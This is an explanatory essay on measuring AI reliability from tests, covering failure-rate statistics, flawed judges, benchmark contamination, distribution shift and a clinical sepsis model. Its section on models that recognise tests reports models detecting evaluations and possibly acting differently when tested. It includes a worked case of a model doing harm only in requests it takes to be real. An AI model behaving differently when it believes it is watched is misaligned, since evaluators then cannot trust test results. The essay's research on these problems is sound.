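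Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes a warning that such testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

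Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

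It takes even more driving to show that the cars are better than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 54.5 deaths and the safer cars in about 43.6. The cars' count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √43.6, or about 6.6. The gap of 10.9 is about 1.65 standard deviations, which is just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises this kind of calculation because it uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That objection matters for a fleet with two or three fatal crashes but much less for one with more than 40, and it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles.

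Language models are easier to test than aircraft or cars because many copies can answer requests at once. If each answer cost a tenth of a cent, three billion answers would cost $3 million, and a person or a program would still have to check them all. Several teams have looked for ways to learn more from each test, but each method relies on an additional assumption.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

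A language model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a dangerous request many times and then comply. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model a set of safety prompts, repeating each one 100 times. About 5.5% of the answers were failures at temperature 0, and 7.6% at temperature 1. A prompt with a 5.5% chance of failure would pass three trials 84% of the time, so a benchmark with one to three answers per prompt can easily miss the failure.

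In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They measure each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is writing a specific text, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, without waiting for the model to write it. They then examine how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

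Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.1%. Between the two, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that −ln p keeps falling by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. The next values are 5.2 and 3.9, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

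They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high. About a third were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

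Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although the same information can be phrased in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method needs fewer tests because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while a popular model may answer billions. A failure that only an unusual phrase triggers might not affect the ten highest probabilities. The result is therefore a forecast, without the guarantee that a confidence limit provides. It can still give a developer an early warning. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer,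 the probability that at least one will do so is 63%.

### Testing where failures cluster

A system that works 99.999% of the time has "five-nines" reliability. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million ordinary tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number through importance sampling, in which researchers test failure-prone inputs more often than they normally occur and then correct the estimate for the difference.

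The study used school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. One problem asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has. About 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b on this problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Suppose 2/7 normally appears in 5% of the versions. A team could put it in half of 10,000 tests, ten times its usual share, and count each failure with 2/7 as a tenth of a failure. Eight failures with 2/7 and none elsewhere would give an estimated failure rate of 0.8 in 10,000, or 0.008%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would find an average of less than one failure in 10,000 tests, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

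Kim and colleagues don't need to know about 2/7 in advance, because their program starts with random versions of a problem, records which names and numbers appear in the failures, and makes those more likely in the next round. After ten rounds it estimates the failure rate. Most of the savings were more than twofold. The largest was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. The method saved almost nothing on another problem, where the same model's failures were more common and more evenly spread.

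The factor of 156 also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. They asked the model each question 16 times, took a vote among the answers, and counted a failure only if the correct answer did not win. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves consistent ones, so with only four answers per vote, more random mistakes remained and the saving on that problem almost disappeared. A user who asks once will also encounter these random mistakes.

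This method assumes that failures cluster and that the search has found the important clusters. In the golf-ball example, the 5,000 tests without 2/7 produced no failures, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.06% on those versions, about seven times the estimated total. Kim and colleagues could check their intervals because each problem had only about 100,000 versions and they had run the models on all of them. Nobody can run a coding assistant on every request that people might send. Where a million tests produced no failures, the search had no failures to learn from, and the researchers reported the usual upper limit on the failure rate in such cases.

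### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

A proof can remove the need to test part of the input range. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give the example of a safety monitor that receives small numbers far more often than large ones. A solver, a program that searches for logical proofs, shows that the monitor works for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the inputs in use. The solver can't settle the rest, so the researchers sample only from those, and each test is about 175 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

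If the unproved cases make up a share w of all uses, the number of tests without a failure needed for a target failure rate falls from 3/target to 3w/target. A target of one in a billion takes 3 million tests when w is one in 1,000, and 3,000 when w is one in a million. If w is below the target, no tests are needed, because the overall failure rate would be below the target even if every unproved case failed.

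These large savings are calculated, but Ray and Thakkar also tested their software on 126 small programs from a verification competition. It found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, while a method that used only the solver did so for 51. It gave a narrower range than plain sampling on 64 programs and a wider one on the other 62. When failures are fairly common, using the solver takes more work than it saves.

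The method works only if the program is simple enough for a solver to prove most cases, and we must know exactly how often each input occurs in use. None of the test programs was a neural network. The approach might suit small controllers, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that existing verifiers can handle. For a coding assistant, w would be close to 1.

### Certifying a task one step at a time

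Some safety tests measure whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Developers want to rule out success on these tests. Complete successes are rare, so researchers split the task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared position before each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what developers can conclude if the agent never passes a milestone.

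One reanalysis used a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If the chance of success p is the same at every milestone, 40 failures in a row have probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.025 gives an upper bound on p of 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. The probability of passing all four milestones is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006.

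The 40 tests can be used to estimate how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which allows 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit drops to 10 attempts.

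Multiplying the milestone success rates saves much testing, but it assumes that, whatever happened earlier, an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test. It also assumes that the agent can't complete the task without passing every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between the prepared positions and real use the "transport assumption", and the milestone tests don't check it. Suppose an agent passes all four milestones in the 5% of campaigns where it finds a useful document, and passes none in the rest. It completes the task in 5% of campaigns, but multiplying its four 5% success rates gives an estimate of about one in 160,000.

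### Later cases, later versions

All these calculations assume that test cases come from the same source as later cases, so distribution shift can invalidate them. People who deliberately search for weaknesses are a particular problem. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt their requests to the model's answers, but a real attacker can keep changing a request until it works.

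The tests also have to be independent, so 3,000 clean tests on only 30 software projects would not establish a failure rate below one in 1,000 for projects in general. The system has to stay the same, and strictly speaking any change restarts the count of clean tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Further training to correct one kind of answer may also alter weights that a learned system uses for other answers.

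### When the judge makes mistakes

Counting failures requires someone or something to recognise them. A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but it will miss some failures and flag some good answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rates of both errors from a small set of answers that people have also judged, then uses those rates to correct the model's failure count for the large set.

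In a worked example, the developer wants to show that a model fails less than 25% of the time. People check 100 answers and find 20 failures and 80 good answers. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures (90%) and 4 of the 80 good answers (5%). The share of answers that it should flag is

5% + (90% − 5%) × failure rate.

The judge would flag 26.25% of the answers from a model exactly at the 25% limit. The developer can't accept just any lower figure, because the judge's two error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge labels 10,000 further answers, chance in those labels contributes a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points, but uncertainty about the judge's rates of missed failures and false alarms contributes 1.7 and 1.8 points respectively. The combined standard error is 2.5 points. For the model to pass at the 5% significance level, the judge therefore has to flag less than 26.25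 − 1.645 × 2.5, or about 22.1%, of the answers.

That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 20%. With only the 100 human labels, the developer would have to find 17 failures or fewer. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a measured failure rate of 24% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and a larger set of human labels narrows it. Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers broadly agreed with the theory. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, usually certified more of the models that deserved it, but it gives developers less information about what is wrong with the judge.

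Rare failures are much harder to measure. With the same judge and a limit of 1%, a model at the limit would have 5.85% of its answers flagged, and a perfect model would have 5%. Even if people checked 1,000 good answers to estimate the false alarm rate, the remaining uncertainty would mean that a model could pass only if less than about 4.7% of its answers were flagged, so a model that never failed would usually not pass. Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone. If a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures meets this condition only if it wrongly flags less than about 0.2% of good answers.

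If a judge misses some failures, the rule of three sets too low a limit on the failure rate, even if the judge never raises a false alarm. When the judge catches only half of the failures, n tests without a flag support an upper limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtle security hole in a program, no number of tests will put a limit on how often that kind occurs. Human labels don't solve this if people miss the same failures.

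### Using evidence from before the test

In a message quoted by Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends the driving calculation for cases where miles without an accident are the only evidence. Developers usually know something else about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to include that knowledge. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior confidence works like b extra hours of running without failure. The chance of another t clean hours is then

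(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

A developer who can test a system for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance that it will then run for a million hours without failure needs b to be 999,000, so nearly all of the confidence would have to exist before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can justify such strong beliefs about complex software. The record of earlier products could provide some support. But if a company's last ten systems all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of missing its target. A proof can add confidence, but it applies to a formal description that may not match the real product. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically.

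Engineers who build bridges and engines can also rely on safety margins, since a part that survives a heavy load will normally survive a lighter one. Software has no equivalent rule, and learned systems are probably worse. Models from two training runs can get the same test score but behave differently on other requests, so a good record for last year's coding assistant is weak evidence about this year's. A new version also often has abilities its predecessor lacked, so it can fail in new ways.

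Prior evidence matters less when the reliability target is modest. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. If the coding-assistant team can accept an assistant that breaks working code on one request in 1,000, testing it on 3,000 independent, representative requests without a failure would be enough, even with no prior belief.

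## Why a good test result may not hold on new data or tasks

If a coding assistant completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the calculation based on that result is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests represent real use. The tasks may not measure the ability the developers care about, or the answers may have been in the training data. Users may send requests unlike those in the tests, and two models with the same test score can respond to them quite differently. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. These problems can affect even a correctly calculated and highly significant result.

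### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose each of the coding-assistant team's 500 tasks comes with a precise description of a bug. A high score then shows that the assistant can fix well-described bugs, but it is weak evidence that the assistant can work out what is wrong when a user writes only "it crashes sometimes".

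In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined construct validity in 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with a keyword search and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

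Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Neither more statistics nor more questions from the same exam would fix this, because the arithmetic would still be easy.

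The percentages in the review are approximate. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

A benchmark with a vague definition can still be useful if models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found some support for this in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, where 1 means they ranked the models identically. But correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, so a model's score on one set was sometimes almost no help in predicting its score on another.

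Kearns tried to measure the abilities behind the scores with latent factors, a method that psychologists use for personality and intelligence tests. The method assumes that a few unobserved abilities explain most of the pattern in the scores. For example, a set of logic questions might follow the formula

score = 0.8 × reasoning + 0.1 × vocabulary + error,

with everything measured in standard deviations from the average. A model one standard deviation above average in reasoning, and average in vocabulary, should then score 0.8 standard deviations above average.

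In the standard version of this analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns argues that this factor mostly stands in for the number of weights in a model, although earlier researchers had interpreted such factors as general ability. In Kearns's own version, size influences several separate abilities. This version's predictions for question sets left out of the analysis had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one question set. All 19 sets were multiple-choice and rather artificial, so even a clear success would have shown only that results on such tests agree with one another.

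### Leakage and contamination

Leakage occurs when a model benefits during training from information it won't have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles reviews that found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Some researchers trained and tested a model on different images of the same patients, then claimed it would work for new patients. Others predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether a person took medicine for it.

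Kapoor and Narayanan divided leakage into eight types and re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All of these papers contained leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

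For language models, the usual concern is contamination, in which benchmark questions or answers enter the training data. Developers collect much of this data from the web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so developers struggle to exclude every copy. Even a benchmark with restricted access can enter the training data indirectly, for example when one model trains on another's output.

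A small amount of contamination can raise a score by more than a typical improvement does. If 50 of the 500 programming tasks were in the training data and the assistant had memorised their solutions, it would solve all 50. At its usual 31% on the other 450, it would solve about 140 more, for a total score of 38%. That seven-point gain is more than three times the gain the team reported.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have completed the main stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although the prompt contained none of them. The researchers counted a question as leaked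 only if the model reproduced it in full with the reference answer.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a misspelling in the original, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. A base model from DeepSeek reproduced 9% and 0%, respectively. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark entries, counting every leaked question as wrong.

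| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh because it assumes the model could not have answered any leaked question without being trained on it. The published figures imply that ERNIE also solved all six HumanEval problems it did not recite. On OpenBookQA, it correctly answered about 97% of the unrecited questions and 99% of the recited ones. It may have memorised the unrecited questions too. The experiment therefore proves that the model was trained on the tests, but not how much this raised its scores.

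*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much leaked answers raise test scores by deliberately exposing models to them. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four plausible answers. The correct answer depended on a private record that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of each model on the records for half of the tasks and another copy on the rest, so every task could be given to a copy that had seen its answer and a copy that hadn't. The copies that hadn't seen the answer scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. These figures don't translate directly to an ordinary benchmark, where a good model would have solved many of the leaked questions anyway.

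When Singh reworded the tasks, nearly all of the gain remained. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models, with up to 344 million weights, on text that contained as many as 3,162 copies of a set of mathematics problems. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but the gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had to reproduce a whole solution word by word, while Singh's needed only a single fact that the rewording left unchanged. A team that rewords its benchmark and sees no drop in the score therefore can't rule out contamination.

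Developers often filter out training texts that share long strings of words with a benchmark, but this misses texts that state the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such texts in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these texts.

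Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on reworded problems helps a model on questions it has not seen. They reworded half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and mixed the new versions into the training data for three models, at a rate based on what they had found in the Olmo 3 data. Scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. A team could therefore keep half of its test questions secret and still get an inflated score. The effect varied by benchmark, and reworded versions of one set of logic puzzles gave no gain.

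Arguably this is harmless, because users mostly ask for common things and a model that has practised them is useful however it learned. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a reasonable aim for a developer, but they think developers who pursue it should say so, since a model that does well on familiar problems may not be able to handle unfamiliar ones. The coding assistant's practice helps someone who asks for a standard sorting function but may not help someone with an unusual program.

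Memorised tests can also affect what an agent does. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes giving the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the agent included the exact range for each voice, which the hidden tests check but the task never mentions. According to a language model that judged the transcripts, the agent appeared to state such hidden rules while solving 9 out of 63 tasks, compared with 1 out of 63 for its predecessor. The paper also cites an earlier audit in which a Kimi K3.1 agent kept following a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

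### Distribution shift

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues showed that a subtle distribution shift, or change in the inputs, can lower a model's accuracy. For years researchers had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Recht's team gathered 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from about 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, from about 57% to 44%.

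The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old photographs went with slightly more than one point on the new ones. This is evidence against a worry many researchers had, that years of choosing methods by their scores on the same photographs had produced classifiers that were good only at those photographs. If that had happened, the newest classifiers should have lost the most.

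The experiment therefore supports comparisons between models better than claims about reliability. The 83% classifier was still a better choice than the 57% one for the new photographs, because the shift lowered both scores by similar amounts. But the best classifier made 28 mistakes per 100 new photographs, up from 17 on the original test.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the drop came from how Recht's team had selected the photographs. The team had matched new photographs to old ones by how often people agreed with the label. Because only a few people judged each photograph, some ambiguous ones got high agreement by luck and entered the new set, which made it harder than the old one. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This makes the result less alarming for image classifiers, but it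 also means that a difference careful researchers overlooked moved the scores by about eight points.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. Some of the modified tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop. Rankings are also less dependable when one model has seen far more of the test than its rivals, as ERNIE had.

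A shift in the data can invalidate a statistical guarantee as well as a score. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked small language models to state their confidence with each answer. The system gives the answer if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Shen used 200 sample questions to find a threshold that, with 95% confidence, would keep errors below 20% of the answers given. The calculation assumes that later questions come from the same source as the sample. On school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B stayed within the 20% limit. It answered 93% of the questions and got 10.8% of those wrong.

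Shen then reused thresholds from the science questions on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models in this test exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Llama3.1-8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of them wrong. The models' stated confidence was of little use in detecting the problem, since the median stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on both benchmarks. TruthfulQA is designed to mislead, so many real shifts will raise error rates less. But Shen could measure the errors only because TruthfulQA has known answers, which a company usually lacks for its users' questions.

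### Underspecification

A test score can also fail to determine how a model will behave on other inputs. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called underspecification, and illustrated it with an epidemic. In the standard model, infections at first grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Daily rates of 0.3 and 0.1 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The two pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the total number of infections depends on the ratio of the rates. With the first pair, the epidemic eventually reaches about 94% of the population, and with the second, about 58%.

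In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the usual test photographs, the 50 models averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The team then applied stress tests, which use altered or unusual inputs to reveal differences that the normal test misses. On coarsely pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. With 50,000 photographs, the choice of images contributes a standard error of only about 0.2 points, so most of this variation came from real differences between the models.

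Repeated training runs measure how much a method's score varies on the test the team has chosen, but they can miss differences that appear on other data. In one image-recognition experiment, changing the random seed used in training made almost no difference to how models performed on ordinary photographs. But the models had learned different ways of recognising the same objects, and they failed differently when the fine detail was removed. Similarly, tasks in English would not reveal a difference between two coding assistants that appears only in Portuguese.

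Few users upload coarsely pixelated photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the 50 models would have disappointed them. It does suggest that developers could use such a stress test to choose among models. If the pixelated scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 models should score about 25%, five points above the average, and choosing it would barely reduce ordinary accuracy. Most of this lead would persist on more photographs of the same kind, unlike the lead of the best variant in a small benchmark. But developers have to guess which stress tests matter, because a model that copes well with pixelation may be no better than the others at recognising objects in fog.

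### Models that recognise a test

Statisticians usually assume that the thing they are measuring doesn't know about the measurement, which is doubtful for the latest language models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's report on its tests of the model, which says that the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

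Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model chose "test". They summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

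The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Li and colleagues asked the models the question directly, so they regard these scores as an upper limit on what the models would detect unprompted. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may differ from the traffic a company sees. The scores also depended partly on which model had written a transcript, because all the models judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be especially similar to real use.

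A model's output doesn't always show whether it has detected a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained a simple classifier on the numbers that each of six models computes internally while reading a prompt. For every model, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

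Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. This is the strongest reason to keep trusting test results, although a model could act on a suspicion without mentioning it. But models' behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, including in work that Anthropic describes in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The size of the effect probably differs between models and between kinds of test, so a developer can't assume that it is zero.

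Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the requests it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will do it in 0.1% of them. A million tests would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.094% to 0.106%, but the rate in deployment would be 1% if the model never mistook a real request for a test. If it recognised every test, even three million tests without harmful behaviour would put no upper limit on the rate in deployment. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model may behave worse if it believes that its actions have no real consequences.

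### Why more test cases do not help

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not bias, the difference between the average result on test cases and the result in real use. If p is the success rate on test cases and n is the number of cases, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is

√(bias² + p(1 − p)/n).

Only the second term contains n. Suppose the coding assistant would solve 33% of an unlimited supply of benchmark tasks but only 25% of its users' requests. The bias is then 8 percentage points.

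| Number of tasks | 95% interval around a score of 33% | Chance that the interval includes 25% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% to 42% | About 60% | 9.3 points |
| 500 | 29% to 37% | About 3% | 8.3 points |
| 50,000 | 32.6% to 33.4% | Almost zero | 8.0 points |

With 100 tasks, the confidence interval around a benchmark score is so wide that it often includes the system's true performance on users' tasks. With 50,000, the interval almost always excludes that value, even though the calculation is correct and the score is an excellent estimate of performance on the benchmark.

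All five problems contribute to the first term. 50,000 tasks that each describe a bug precisely reveal no more about vague requests than 500 do. A larger sample from a website that the developers used for training contains roughly the same share of memorised answers. More tasks in English don't show how the assistant handles Portuguese, whether the problem is that users' requests have changed or that two training runs differ in a way the English tasks can't detect. A model that recognises 90% of 500 tests will also recognise about 90% of 50,000 similar ones.

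The team needs different data to reduce the bias. It could write new tasks after training has finished, draw them from projects the benchmark doesn't cover, and stress-test several trained models on requests users are likely to make. The assistant may still behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so the team would also need records of how the assistant behaves with real users.

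## Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare a medical system's predictions with real outcomes. One well-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released in 2018. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. The model is a learned system that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data such as laboratory results and medication, and warns staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

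### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic tested its sepsis prediction model at three sites. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

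Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that, at standard alert settings, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. At these rates, the model would flag roughly 190 of every 1,000 patients, catching 23 of the 70 with sepsis and missing the other 47.

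Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis. That definition relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The disagreement was therefore partly about construct validity.

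The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score may reflect what they already suspect. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons Epic's results differed from those of outside researchers.

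Later evaluations confirmed that the model performed poorly on average, but also showed large differences between hospitals. The 2026 meta-analysis combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results from individual evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would perform well at another.

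### The second model matched its tests

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues evaluated it at four American health systems, on 227,091 patient visits recorded while the hospitals were using the model. At each health system, they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
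|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

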